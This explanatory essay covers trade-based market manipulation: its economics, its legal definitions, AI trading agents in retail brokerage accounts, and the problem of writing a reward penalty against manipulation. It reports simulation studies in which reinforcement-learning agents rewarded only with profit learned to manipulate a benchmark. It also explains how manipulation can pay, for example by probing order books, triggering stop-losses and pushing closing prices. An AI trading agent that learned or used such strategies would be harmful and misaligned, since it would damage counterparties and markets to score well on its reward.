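# Forbidding market manipulation by AI trading agents when economists disagree on what it is

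## What is trade-based manipulation, and why is it hard to forbid?

Trade-based manipulation is moving a market price by genuine buying and selling, without false statements, in order to profit from the move. Somebody willingly takes the other side of every trade. The United States has prohibited stock manipulation since the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but according to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018), federal courts remain split on whether trading alone can ever break that law. Economists still dispute whether such trading can be profitable, whom it harms and how it differs from skilful trading.

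The dispute now concerns more people than judges and professional traders, because in 2026 several retail brokers began letting AI agents trade in customers' accounts. An AI agent is a program that chooses on its own which orders to place to pursue a goal someone has given it. Whoever sets the goal will usually want to forbid the agent from manipulating the market, and will then have to define manipulation.

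### How a trade moves a price

Most stocks trade on electronic exchanges, and each exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing commitments to buy or sell. A trader adds to the list by sending a limit order, which commits the trader to buy or sell up to a stated number of shares at a stated price until the trader cancels it. A trader who doesn't want to wait sends a market order, which executes at once at the best price on the list. The bid is the highest price any buyer has posted, and the offer is the lowest price any seller has posted. If the bid for a share is $10.00 and the offer is $10.10, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it back loses ten cents.

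That ten-cent gap is one measure of liquidity, meaning how cheaply and quickly a trader can buy or sell a given amount. For a large order, the depth of the book also matters. Someone who wants 50,000 shares will use up the cheapest offers and then have to take more expensive ones, so a big purchase by itself raises the price.

Buying also raises prices for a second reason, which matters more for manipulation. Much of the order book comes from professional liquidity suppliers, today mostly high-frequency trading firms, which make money by buying at the bid and selling at the offer. They cannot tell which of their customers are uninformed traders, who buy because they have savings to invest or sell because they need cash, and which are informed traders, who have a better estimate of the share's worth than the current price implies. An informed trader buys only when the offer is too low, so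 the supplier loses on average to informed traders and has to earn the money back from everybody else. As Fox and colleagues explain, the supplier protects itself by setting the offer at what it would believe the share to be worth if the next order were a purchase, and the bid at what it would believe if the next order were a sale.

Suppose a share is worth either $9 or $11, with even odds, and one trader in five knows which. The informed traders buy if it is worth $11 and sell if it is worth $9, while the rest buy or sell at random. The next order is then a buy with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 if the share is worth $11, and with probability 0.4 if it is worth $9. After a buy order, the chance that the share is worth $11 is therefore 0.6, and the best estimate of its value rises from $10 to 0.6 × $11 + 0.4 × $9 = $10.20. A market maker therefore sets the offer at $10.20 and, by the same arithmetic,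 the bid at $9.80. A second buy order in a row raises the estimate to about $10.38.

The supplier cannot tell informed buyers from uninformed ones, so a buy order raises its estimate by the same amount whoever sends it. Fox and colleagues work through a case in which a manipulator with no information buys 1,000 shares a day for ten days. Each day's extra buying raises both quotes by ten cents, so a share quoted at $10.00 bid and $10.10 offered ends at $11.00 and $11.10, though nothing about the company has changed. The change in price that a trade causes is its price impact, and trade-based manipulation is trading for the sake of that impact.

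Such a price does not last forever. Some traders specialize in checking whether news explains a price move, and they trade against the move if they find none. But checking takes time, and the price stays where the manipulator left it until they are confident that there is no news.

Economists judge a market largely by its liquidity and its price accuracy, or how close the market price is to the asset's underlying value. For a share, that value is the cash the company will eventually earn for its owners. Accurate prices help steer capital to firms with good projects and expose managers who do badly. Liquid markets make it cheaper for firms to raise money and for savers to rearrange what they own. Informed trading makes prices more accurate but reduces liquidity, because it leads liquidity suppliers to widen the gap between bid and offer. In the example above, if two traders in five were informed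 instead of one, the quotes would be $9.60 and $10.40.

A benchmark is a published price or average, computed from trades, that other contracts use to settle. One example is a stock's closing price, which mutual funds use to value their holdings and derivative contracts use to determine payouts. A benchmark lets a fairly small amount of trading determine payments on a much larger amount of contracts. Banks have paid billions of dollars in fines and settlements over alleged benchmark manipulation.

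### What sets it apart from other manipulation

People use the word "manipulation" loosely. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, quotes a cotton trader who told a Senate committee that the word covered any operation "that does not suit the gentleman who is speaking at the moment". But some kinds of manipulation are easy enough to tell apart.

The simplest kind of manipulation uses a false statement. A trader spreads a damaging lie about a company, buys the shares while they are cheap, waits for the truth to come out and sells. The lie gives rule-writers something definite to prohibit. A similar kind uses a real but misleading act. Pirrong retells how managers of the American Steel and Wire Company bet against their own stock, announced that they were shutting the mills, profited when the price fell and then reopened the mills.

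A corner works through a shortage. In a futures contract, the seller promises to deliver a commodity at a fixed place and time. If one trader holds contracts for more of the commodity than is available there, the sellers must bring in supplies from further and further away or pay the trader's price to be released. Pirrong has documented 124 corners and squeezes in the United States between 1867 and 1921. During two of the cotton corners, English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool back across the Atlantic, and it returned to England afterwards. The cornerer does trade, but moves the price by controlling a supply that others are bound to deliver, and this works even if no one misreads an order.

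Trade-based manipulation relies on price impact alone and requires neither a lie nor a shortage. It comes in two versions that behave quite differently.

In the first, the trader has nothing at stake except the trades themselves. The trader buys, pushing the price up, and then sells the whole holding, a sequence called a round trip. It earns money only if buying raises the price more than selling lowers it. If the two effects are equal, the trader just pays the gap between bid and offer. Fox and colleagues call this strategy "naked" manipulation and think the conditions for it are fairly rare.

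In the second version, the trader also has an outside position, which is a holding or contract whose value depends on the price the trader is moving. Lawyers call it an external interest. An executive whose bonus depends on the share price on a particular day has one, and so does a fund manager who reports quarterly results at closing prices. The trades can lose money, and often will, but the trader still profits if they lose less than the outside position gains. If the outside position pays *k* dollars for each dollar the trader moves the price, a push of *d* dollars is worth making whenever *k* × *d* is larger than the cost of the push. Fox and colleagues observe that this condition is easy to meet when the outside position is substantial.

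### Four test trades

Definitions of manipulation tend to seem less reasonable when applied to a particular trade than they do in the abstract. Four simple trades show most of the problems.

In trade A, a trader buys 1,000 shares on the exchanges at an average of $55, driving the price up, and then sells them off-exchange at $57, because prices there react less to a sale. The trader earns $2,000, has no outside position and has made no false statements. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, calls this manipulation. But good traders routinely buy in one place and sell where the terms are better, and Barr and co-authors grant that one can reasonably see trade A as clever trading.

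In trade B, a trader holds a contract that pays $100,000 for every dollar of a stock's closing price. Just before the close, the trader buys shares heavily, raising the closing price by $0.30, and loses $5,000 on the shares. The contract gains $30,000, so the trader is $25,000 ahead. This is the version with an outside position, and it is probably not rare. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate, which they call perhaps speculative, that about one percent of closings on four North American exchanges between 1999 and 2005 involved manipulation.

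Trade C is meant as an example of innocent trading. A buyer studies a company whose shares trade at $50 and correctly concludes that they are worth $60. The buyer's orders push the price to $56. This is a far larger move than in trade B, and people who sold along the way would have done better to wait. But the price is now $4 from the shares' value, instead of $10. Pirrong distinguishes manipulation from informed trading by distortion: both move prices, but manipulation makes them less accurate.

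In trade D, a fund makes the same trades as the trader in B, at the same times before the close, because it needs the shares. Perhaps new investors have sent it money and it has promised to invest at the closing price. The closing price again rises by $0.30. The fund holds no contract and gains nothing from a higher close, and it would have preferred that the price not rise.

Someone with only the order records could not tell B from D. The orders, the price impact and any harm a false closing price does to third parties are the same. The cases differ in the reason for trading and in a contract that may be held in another account at another firm. A and C are also hard to tell apart, though less so. Both begin with a run of purchases that pushes the price up, and the buyer in C may well sell later, once the price reflects the research. Fox and colleagues warn that to an outside observer this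 kind of trading can look very much like a manipulative round trip, and they would punish the manipulative kind only on proof that the trader had good reason to expect the lopsided price reaction.

Looking at who made money doesn't help either. A, B and C all profit, and of the four traders only the fund gains nothing from the price move.

### Writing the prohibition down

A developer can train a trading agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The agent receives the prices, the order book and its own holdings, and places an order. A formula called the reward function then scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring choices more likely. After enough simulated trading days, the agent does whatever has tended to score well, without needing a theory of why it works.

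For a trading agent, "make a profit" is about as easy a reward to write as one could ask for:

reward = (cash + shares × price + value of other contracts) after the trade − the same sum before it

The formula includes the price, which the agent's own orders move. The agent can therefore score well either by holding assets that rise or by pushing up the price of assets it holds, and the formula credits both equally. Trade A scores $2,000 and trade B $25,000. Trade C also scores well once the market price reaches $60. Trade D has a harmless purpose but scores minus $5,000 if the fund has overpaid by as much as the trader in B lost. An agent with this reward would never learn to make trade D unless the developer added a term for the fund's need for the shares. The danger is more than theoretical, since some agents in simulated markets have learned to manipulate when instructed only to make a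 profit.

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty:

reward = profit − penalty × *M*, where *M* is 1 if the trade is manipulation and 0 if it is not

The whole difficulty now lies in defining *M*. This is the specification problem. The goal is simple to state, but there is no agreed description of which ways of reaching it are forbidden. The developer has to supply a value of *M* for any sequence of orders the agent might try, including sequences that no human trader has thought of. If *M* is too narrow, the agent will tend to learn the profitable trades just outside it. If *M* is too broad, it rules out C and D, so the agent can neither act on good research nor fill an ordinary order at the close.

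The statutes give the developer little help in defining *M*. Section 9(a)(2) of the 1934 Act covers a series of transactions that creates trading activity or affects the price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Fox and colleagues point out that the first half fits virtually any trading strategy, since every trade is trading activity and many affect the price. Only the purpose clause, then, separates manipulation from ordinary trading. Section 10(b) prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device" but leaves "manipulative" undefined. When the SEC tried to define the term by rule, it referred readers back to Section 9.

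The academic literature offers many more definitions. Pirrong proposes defining manipulation as intentional conduct that makes prices diverge from their competitive level. To use that as *M*, a developer would need to know what the price would have been without the trade, and what counts as intention in a program. Pirrong also concedes that people dispute how to treat someone who foreseeably distorts a price while pursuing another purpose. That question came up in litigation over aluminium warehouses, whose owners allegedly slowed the release of metal to earn more storage fees, and trade D raises much the same issue. The economists Albert Kyle and S. Viswanathan would call a strategy manipulation only if it reduces both price accuracy and liquidity. Fox and colleagues find this too narrow, since a strategy might badly harm one while slightly improving the other. The legal scholars Daniel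 Fischel and David Ross concluded in 1991 that no satisfactory definition exists and that the law should drop the concept.

Human traders have worked under this vagueness for ninety years. They can ask compliance officers and risk losing their careers, so most stay well clear of manipulation without knowing exactly where the line is. An agent in training has only the number it is trained to maximize. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, so its user can type "do not manipulate the market". But the model must then define *M* itself, drawing on what people have written about manipulation, and they do not agree.

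### AI agents in brokerage accounts

The agents that retail customers can now use are mostly of this second type. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) reported in July that at least ten brokers and platform vendors had connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of the year, and that no regulator had written rules aimed at the practice. One of the brokers, eToro, began letting customers delegate trades to their own agents in March, inside sub-accounts with a fixed budget. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, whose review of AI in retail finance prompted the report, chose to rely on its existing rules. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, connected ChatGPT and Claude to user accounts in June, according to *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026). The same article included a warning from FINRA, the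 American brokerage industry's own regulator, that trading agents can act beyond their authority.

The biggest release came at the end of September, when Robinhood, an American broker, began giving all of its roughly 29 million customers access to agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts with an earlier, more technical version. A customer can ask for $200 of Ford shares or tell the agent to look for opportunities overnight. By default the customer approves each order, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that customers can switch approvals off and still bear the loss from a bad trade.

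Interactive Brokers, which serves more active traders, made a similar change within five months. Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its link to Claude in June and stressed that the client approved every trade. In October, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 stocks, options and exchange-traded funds and to submit trades based on criteria the client had set. Bulusu (2026), in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*, confirms that clients do not have to approve these orders individually.

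Other firms are more wary. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reported in late October that Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase were blocking agents that try to log in as the customer. Schwab does let language models connect through channels it controls. The models cannot move money out, but a growing number of clients trade through them.

These safeguards protect the customer. Separate accounts, spending limits and approval screens cap what an agent can lose. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes a proposed "know your agent" framework under which a firm would establish whom an agent acts for, what it may do, how the customer has documented that authority, what records exist and who is liable. A firm could establish all of this about an agent that was making trade B.

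Most retail accounts are too small to move the price of a large stock; a $200 order won't affect Ford's. Thinly traded shares are easier to move, and most of the 142 SEC manipulation cases between 1990 and 2001 that Fox and colleagues describe involved small, illiquid securities. Judging each account by its own size may also miss the combined effect of many accounts. By late September, agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day, and Roberts raises the possibility, so far hypothetical, of many agents moving into or out of the same asset together.

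## Can moving a price by trading alone make money, and whom does it harm?

Fischel and Ross, the legal scholars who wanted the law to drop the concept of manipulation, argued that nobody can expect to make money by pushing a price up with purchases and then selling. If they are right, a trader who tries this will lose money and stop, and an agent that learns from its profits should stop too, so a developer would not need to define *M*.

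One of their two reasons was that trades hardly move the price of a large company's shares, because other securities offer much the same cash flows. When someone bids for the shares, shareholders sell at about the current price and buy a substitute. Fox and colleagues answer that liquidity suppliers can never rule out that a buyer knows something they don't, so orders generally move the price at least a little.

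The other reason is better because it takes into account that trades move prices. Traders who read a run of purchases as a sign of good news should also read a run of sales as a sign of bad news. Selling the shares then lowers the price by as much as buying them raised it, and the manipulator also pays the gap between bid and offer. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem. The argument holds as long as purchases and sales move the price equally, and most replies give reasons why they might not.

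### Passing for an informed buyer

The legal scholar Steve Thel answered Fischel and Ross in *$850,000 in Six Minutes* (1993). Yadlin's *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* (2001) calls Thel's article the best case for the traditional view and summarizes its argument as follows. Rational informed traders don't want to move the price, since they want to buy as cheaply as they can. Everyone else therefore assumes that reported prices come from people who were trying to get a good deal, and is misled when someone deliberately overpays to raise the price.

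That explains how a purchase can mislead, but not why rational investors would go on being misled once they know that manipulators exist. Allen and Gale (1992) address this with a model in which everyone is rational and a speculator with no information simply buys shares and sells them again. The speculator can still make a profit, provided other investors think the speculator might be informed.

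Suppose, as a simplified example, that a share is worth $10, or $14 if a takeover is coming. A stranger builds up a large stake, and investors put the chance that the stranger knows of a takeover at one in four. They will therefore pay 0.25 × $14 + 0.75 × $10 = $11 for a share. If the stranger knows nothing and paid $10.50 a share on average, selling at $11 makes a profit of fifty cents a share. An investor who buys one share at $11 every time this happens breaks even, gaining $3 in one case out of four and losing $1 in the other three, so investors have no reason to change their behaviour. If manipulators became more common and the chance that a stranger knew of a takeover fell to one in ten, investors would pay only $10.40 and the stranger would lose money. In this example, manipulation is profitable only while enough of the people who trade this way know of a takeover.

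The manipulator still has to sell without revealing the scheme, so other traders must be eager to buy at the high price. In Aggarwal and Wu's model, the buyers are "information seekers", traders who know nothing about the company themselves but watch prices, volume and rumours for signs that an insider is buying. When they think they see such signs, they compete for shares, and the manipulator sells to them. Having more information seekers would normally make prices more accurate, but in this model it can make them less accurate, because greater competition for the shares raises the manipulator's profit and so attracts more manipulation.

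Aggarwal and Wu tested this on their 142 SEC cases. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell once the manipulation ended, so unraveling did not protect the market in these cases. This is a real problem for Fischel and Ross in practice, but it is weaker evidence about trading alone, because most of the cases involved rumours or wash sales, which are fictitious trades that leave the shares with the same owner. The sample also includes only schemes the SEC chose to pursue, and a failed attempt that left the price unchanged would be unlikely to attract its attention.

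Informed traders can also manipulate prices. *Informed Manipulation* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2002) models a market in which other traders do not know whether an insider is present. It shows that if there are enough rounds of trading before the insider's information becomes public, the insider manipulates in every equilibrium, meaning every stable outcome in which each trader responds as well as possible to the others. The insider sometimes trades against the information, accepting a loss at first so that others misread the later trades.

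### When sales move the price less than purchases

Fox and colleagues challenge the assumption that buying and selling move prices equally. The manipulator from the previous section, whose ten days of buying raised the quotes by a dollar, now sells the 10,000 shares over another ten days. Each day's selling lowers the quotes by only five cents, half as much as a day's buying raised them. The manipulator paid an average of $10.55 a share, sells for an average of about $10.75, and makes $2,000. The quotes end at $10.50 and $10.60, fifty cents above where they began.

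A manipulator can exploit an unequal price reaction only if they can predict it. Allen and Gorton (1991) argue in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* that one such inequality is built into markets. Uninformed traders often have to sell because they need cash, but they can usually choose when to buy, and they prefer to buy when other uninformed buyers are around. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from someone with information, so it moves the price more.

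Fox and colleagues describe three narrower occasions when manipulation could make money. In the first, a company is about to report its earnings, and liquidity suppliers react strongly to any imbalance of orders because they worry about insiders. They react less after the report, so a manipulator can buy before it and sell after. This is risky because real insiders may be trading the other way, and the manipulator may be left with a large holding when bad news arrives.

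A manipulator can also profit when many traders have left stop-loss orders, instructions to trade automatically once the price crosses a set level. Traders who have bet on a fall use them to buy if the price rises too far, so a manipulator who pushes the price up to that level triggers their purchases as well. Finally, the order book may be "fragile" on one side, with few offers near the current price and nobody quick to replace them. A modest purchase then raises the price a long way, while a sale to the buyers on the other side lowers it less.

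Stop-loss orders and much of the order book are hidden, so a manipulator has to probe for them with small trades. The economist Adam Clark-Joseph, whose work Fox and colleagues describe, found eight high-frequency traders in a large American stock-index futures market who regularly lost money on small orders and sometimes made a lot on large ones. Clark-Joseph interprets the small orders as tests of whether the book was fragile. The evidence is indirect, since the trading records don't show why the traders placed their orders, but a trader who was just good at forecasting prices would have little reason to keep making small losing trades.

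Market rules can also create the inequality. On August 2, 2004, according to Aggarwal and Wu, Citigroup sold €11 billion worth of about 200 European government bonds within two minutes on an electronic system that required dealers to keep quoting buying and selling prices that were close together. The dealers could not lower their quotes fast enough. Citigroup bought back €4 billion worth of bonds before many dealers stopped trading, and made €15 million.

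In the most lopsided case, the closing trade doesn't move the price. Between 1994 and 1998, 261 companies issued 467 bonds that the holder could exchange for shares at the share price on the day of the exchange. Fox and colleagues give an example with a $250,000 bond and a share at $10. The holder sells 50,000 borrowed shares, driving the price from $10 to $5 and collecting an average of $7.50 per share, or $375,000 in total. At $5, the bond converts into exactly 50,000 shares, which the holder uses to repay the loan without buying anything in the market, for a gain of $125,000. On average, the shares of companies that issued such bonds lost 34 percent over the following year. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that bondholders may have had other reasons to sell, but in one case the SEC obtained recordings of two brothers telling their agents to "clobber" the stock.

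### The shape of price impact

These examples show that Fischel and Ross's argument can fail, and Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when it must. They define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. Their trader has no opinion about where the price is heading and knows only how prices respond to orders. Any expected profit must therefore come from price impact rather than research, so the definition excludes trade C, the purchase by the buyer who had studied the company.

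Whether such a round trip exists depends on how price impact grows with trade size. In this example, prices are measured relative to the starting price, and each trade fills at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys one unit four times, and each purchase raises the price by 1. The purchases fill at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so the trader pays 8 in total and the price rises to 4. The trader then sells all four units in one order.

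| | Impact proportional to size | Impact equal to the square root of size |
|---|---|---|
| Four purchases of one unit | price goes from 0 to 4; trader pays 8 | price goes from 0 to 4; trader pays 8 |
| One sale of four units | price goes from 4 to 0; trader receives 4 × 2 = 8 | price goes from 4 to 2; trader receives 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Profit | 0 | 4 |

With square-root impact, a block of four moves the price only twice as far as a single unit does. The trader gains by buying in small pieces and selling in one block, which moves the price less. If impact grew faster than size, the trader would gain by buying in one block and selling in small pieces. For example, if impact equals the square of size, buying four units at once lifts the price to 16 and costs 32, and selling them one at a time brings in 15.5 + 14.5 + 13.5 + 12.5 = 56.

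With proportional impact, no ordering of the trades helps. If every unit moves the price by *λ*, a trader holding *h* units has moved the price by *λh*, however the trader got there. A further trade of *q* units fills at *λ*(*h* + *q*/2) above the starting price and costs

*q* × *λ*(*h* + *q*/2) = (*λ*/2) × [(*h* + *q*)² − *h*²]

This is the change in (*λ*/2) × (holding)². Over a series of trades, the sum of these changes depends only on the first and last holdings. A round trip starts and ends with a holding of zero, so the total is zero. Any fee or extra trading cost turns it into a loss, as Fischel and Ross predicted.

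Huberman and Stanzl prove that if the market responds to orders in the same way at all times, only proportional impact rules out manipulation, and the response to sales must mirror the response to purchases. Even a slight difference between the two responses allows manipulation if the trader can trade often. Suppose each one-unit purchase raises the price by 1 and each one-unit sale lowers it by 0.9. Buying *m* units one by one and then selling them one by one earns 0.05 × *m*² before costs. With a fee of 1 per trade, ten purchases and ten sales lose 15, but a hundred of each make 300. This assumes that other traders react to a hundred purchases in a row the same way they react to ten, which real traders surely would not do.

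The requirement applies only to permanent impact, the part of a price move that lasts. The temporary part, which fades after the trade, can take many other shapes. Huberman and Stanzl also let the market's response change over time, and they find that a trader can then exploit even proportional impact if the market becomes more liquid too quickly. In one of their examples, a share starts at $10, and each unit bought in the first two periods raises its price by $1, while trades in the third period don't move it. A trader who buys 10 units in each of the first two periods pays $20 and then $30 a unit, sells all 20 at $30, and makes $100. Doubling the size of every trade quadruples the expected profit but only doubles the risk. In the earnings announcement Fox and colleagues describe, the market is likewise illiquid before the news and more liquid after it.

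So is real price impact proportional? Many measurements indicate that it isn't. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, point to a large literature that finds that the immediate impact of a single trade typically grows more slowly than its size. They then analyse a market where permanent impact grows as size raised to a power *δ* below 1 and the trader also pays a temporary cost that rises with the pace of trading. A trader who buys at a steady pace *α* and later sells out faster has an expected profit of the form

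*A* × *α*^(1+*δ*) − *B* × *α*²

where *A* reflects permanent impact and *B* the temporary cost. Because 1 + *δ* is less than 2, the first term is larger when the pace is slow, and the second overtakes it as the pace increases. Trading costs therefore limit the profit without eliminating it. A trader would still have to estimate *A*, *B* and *δ* from noisy prices, and Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that errors in those estimates can wipe out the opportunity.

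Huberman and Stanzl question such measurements. They argue that if permanent impact had these shapes, traders could make unlimited expected profits at negligible relative risk, and no market could survive. The measurements may therefore mix permanent with temporary impact, or overlook changes in liquidity. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014), writing with Jonathan Donier, offer another explanation. Their model reproduces the square-root law, and they prove that it rules out price manipulation. In that model, the square root describes a whole large order that a trader executes in pieces, and the price takes a different path when the trader reverses direction. The example above applied the square root to each trade separately and made every move permanent. Under the square-root law, four small purchases that belonged to one order would raise the price by 2, not 4. Showing that manipulation is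 profitable therefore requires knowing how the price moves when the buyer sells, in addition to finding a curved relation between size and impact.

Pirrong adds that these conditions matter even if nobody manipulates, because the mere possibility affects how prices respond to orders.

### With an outside position, the trades can lose money

None of this protects a market from a trader with an outside position. In the proportional case, the four purchases and the sale earn nothing, but for a while the price is 4 above where it started. If a contract that pays the trader 10 for each unit of price settles then, the trader gains 40 from the increase. Trade B works this way, since the trader bought shares before the close to raise the payout on a contract. It isn't price manipulation by Huberman and Stanzl's definition, because the share trades lose $5,000.

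Thel's title refers to a case of this kind. The investors Ivan Boesky and Carl Icahn held 6,715,700 shares of Gulf & Western, a conglomerate. Its chairman had agreed to buy them back at the New York Stock Exchange price at the time of the sale. The shares were trading at $44.75. According to Fox and colleagues, Boesky told the trader John Mulheren that it would be great if the shares traded at $45. At eleven the next morning, Mulheren's firm ordered 75,000 shares, more than twice the number traded so far that day. The price reached $45, and within ten minutes Boesky and Icahn called the chairman to sell.

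The extra 25 cents brought them $1,678,925. Mulheren's firm was down $64,406 by the close, when the shares stood at $43.63. The jury concluded that Mulheren had bought the shares as a favour to Boesky, though an appeals court later overturned the conviction. If the jury was right, the scheme returned about $26 for every dollar lost on the trades. Fischel and Ross's argument doesn't apply here because the buyer didn't need to sell at a profit.

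### Who pays

Fox and colleagues find that the manipulator's profit comes mostly from liquidity suppliers and not, at least directly, from ordinary investors. In the example where the manipulator made $2,000 on a round trip, the liquidity suppliers lost that $2,000, because they sold at $10.55 on average and bought back at about $10.75. Uninformed investors who bought while the price was too high paid too much, but those who sold received too much by the same amount.

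The suppliers lose again when the price returns to $10.00. They hold the shares they bought back, and whoever first realises that the price is too high sells them more. They have to recover these losses in the long run, so they widen the gap between bid and offer and post fewer shares, and everyone who trades pays a little more.

This cost doesn't fall evenly. Shares that are expensive to trade sell at a discount when a company issues them, and the discount persists as long as the company seems likely to last. An investor who rarely trades gets the discount and seldom pays the wider gap, and so comes out ahead. Frequent traders lose, and so do people who research companies, because trading on what they find now costs more. Fox and colleagues consider this last effect especially unfortunate, since less research means less accurate prices in the long run. More people also make a living by detecting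 and correcting false price moves. This work is useful, but nobody would need to do it if there were no manipulators.

On this account, manipulation is wasteful but not unfair to the average investor, whose gains and losses from it cancel out over many trades. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning does not cover people who trade only occasionally or hold only a few stocks. For example, someone who makes a single sale of inherited shares while manipulation is depressing the price has no later trades to offset the loss.

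The damage a false price does depends on how long it lasts. The company might announce that it knows of no reason for the rise, in which case the price would fall back almost at once. Otherwise, traders who check for news have to correct the price, which takes longer and costs the suppliers more. If those traders never become confident enough to sell, the price may stay wrong until earnings reports show that nothing has improved, or it may never be corrected. Fox and colleagues think a price that is wrong for a few days does little harm to investment, because no sensible firm decides to build a factory based on one week's share price. The main damage is then to liquidity. If the error lasts for months, it can steer capital to the wrong companies.

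When the manipulator has an outside position, the losses fall on people other than liquidity suppliers. The manipulator doesn't need sales to move the price less than purchases do, so liquidity suppliers can expect to earn the usual gap between bid and offer, as they would from any uninformed customer, and have no reason to widen it. The price distortion is also usually brief. Fox and colleagues cite research finding that equity mutual funds, which report results at quarter-end closing prices, beat the S&P 500 index by 0.5 to 2 percentage points on the last day of a quarter and lagged behind it afterwards.

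Whoever holds the other side of the outside position loses, which in the Mulheren case was Gulf & Western. The company could have protected itself by agreeing to pay the day's average price, which would have been far harder to move. But contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars refer to market prices, and it would be expensive for every party to write terms that guard against manipulation and then watch for it. Fox and colleagues conclude that the real harm is to contracting, and that a government can probably police manipulation more cheaply than the parties can.

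### Can a manipulator make a price more accurate?

Yadlin disputes the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that a manipulator moves the price away from the asset's value. Some people who trade to move a price believe the price is wrong, and some of them are right. Thel began by arguing that an informed buyer would want to buy quietly at a low price, but that holds only for a buyer who can wait. Boesky had a great deal of money in one company and wanted to sell. If he also had good reason to think the shares were underpriced, raising the price before selling would have made it more accurate.

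Yadlin's other example is from 1926, when General Motors wanted to merge with the car-body maker Fisher Body but thought Fisher's shares were overpriced. General Motors planned to sell Fisher shares to lower the price. Its president wrote that this would bring the market "more in harmony with the equities". The legal scholar Bernard Black objected that informed investors still profit from such schemes at the expense of uninformed ones, who will then pay less for all shares. Yadlin replied that Fisher's shareholders would merely have learned the true value of their shares sooner.

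To test the idea, Yadlin followed 45 stocks that had been the subject of manipulation charges in Israel over a decade. As a group, they did poorly enough that investors would have gained by selling at the manipulated price. However, the 22 most liquid stocks went on to beat the market by a significant margin, which suggests that their manipulators may have had useful information. The sample is small, and a stock can do well for reasons the manipulator did not foresee. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that every trade meant to move a price must also distort it.

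### Disagreements over fact and over harm

Fox and colleagues would ban a trading strategy only if the answer to four questions is yes:

1. Can one distinguish it in principle from acceptable trading, and does it cause social harm?
2. Does it fit the ordinary meaning of "manipulation"?
3. Can it be expected to make money, and often enough to matter?
4. Can a ban be enforced at a cost lower than its benefits, counting the useful trades it would deter?

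Fischel and Ross answered no to the third question, and also to the fourth, because they thought no observable conduct separates manipulation from honest trading. Fox and colleagues answer yes to all four questions, whether or not the manipulator has an outside position, but they want different proof in each case. For a round trip, which involves no outside position, they look for small probing trades beforehand or direct evidence such as an email. When there is an outside position, they look for purchases just before the price determines its payout.

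The third question is factual. Fischel and Ross were wrong to say that such trading can never be profitable, and a trader with an outside position can easily profit from it. It is still uncertain how often a round trip is profitable without one. Finding out would require measuring how prices respond when the same trader buys and then sells, separately from the effects of news and other people's orders. Enforcement records can't provide these measurements because they omit schemes that failed and schemes that nobody noticed. The speed at which prices correct can also be measured, and it determines whether the trading mainly harms liquidity or price accuracy.

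Better measurements would not settle what counts as harm. Suppose everyone agreed that Boesky had wanted to raise the price, that $45 was closer to the shares' true value, and that Gulf & Western paid $1.7 million more as a result. Yadlin would see no fraud, because the trades were real and the price became more accurate. Thel would object that the purchases misled people about why someone was buying. Fox and colleagues would point out that the company's contract was worth less if the other party could choose the price. Kyle and Viswanathan would not call the trading manipulation, because their definition requires a loss of both price accuracy and liquidity.

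## Do agents told only to make a profit learn to manipulate?

If Fischel and Ross are right, an agent that learns from its profits should stop trying to move prices. Several groups of researchers have tested this in simulated markets. Their agents learned to do things that the researchers called manipulation, but only in markets where it was profitable, and in one case the reward differed slightly from profit.

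### An agent with an outside position

The easiest case should be a trader with an outside position, like the one in trade B. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market in one security whose underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Ten background traders have private reasons to buy or sell it. An eleventh trader can hold at most ten units but also has a contract that pays 40 for every point on a benchmark, so that

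total payoff = result of the trades + 40 × benchmark

The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which gives larger trades more weight. Every order in this market is for a single unit, so the benchmark is a simple average of all trade prices. In half of the simulated settings, the contract pays when the benchmark falls instead.

In this first study, Shearer and colleagues wrote the manipulator's strategy by hand rather than training it. The manipulator calculates a price as a background trader would, then shifts it by a fixed amount in the direction that benefits its contract position. They gave it a choice of five shifts, from zero to 5,000, and searched for equilibria, in which no trader gains by switching to another available strategy. In every setting, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its prices by 2,500, or about 2.5 percent of the security's value.

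In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) then used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to find the strategy. The agent's reward was its trading profit or loss plus the value of its outside position, with no instruction to move the benchmark. It learned to trade at a loss because the outside position gained more than the trades lost. Barr and co-authors also describe this experiment.

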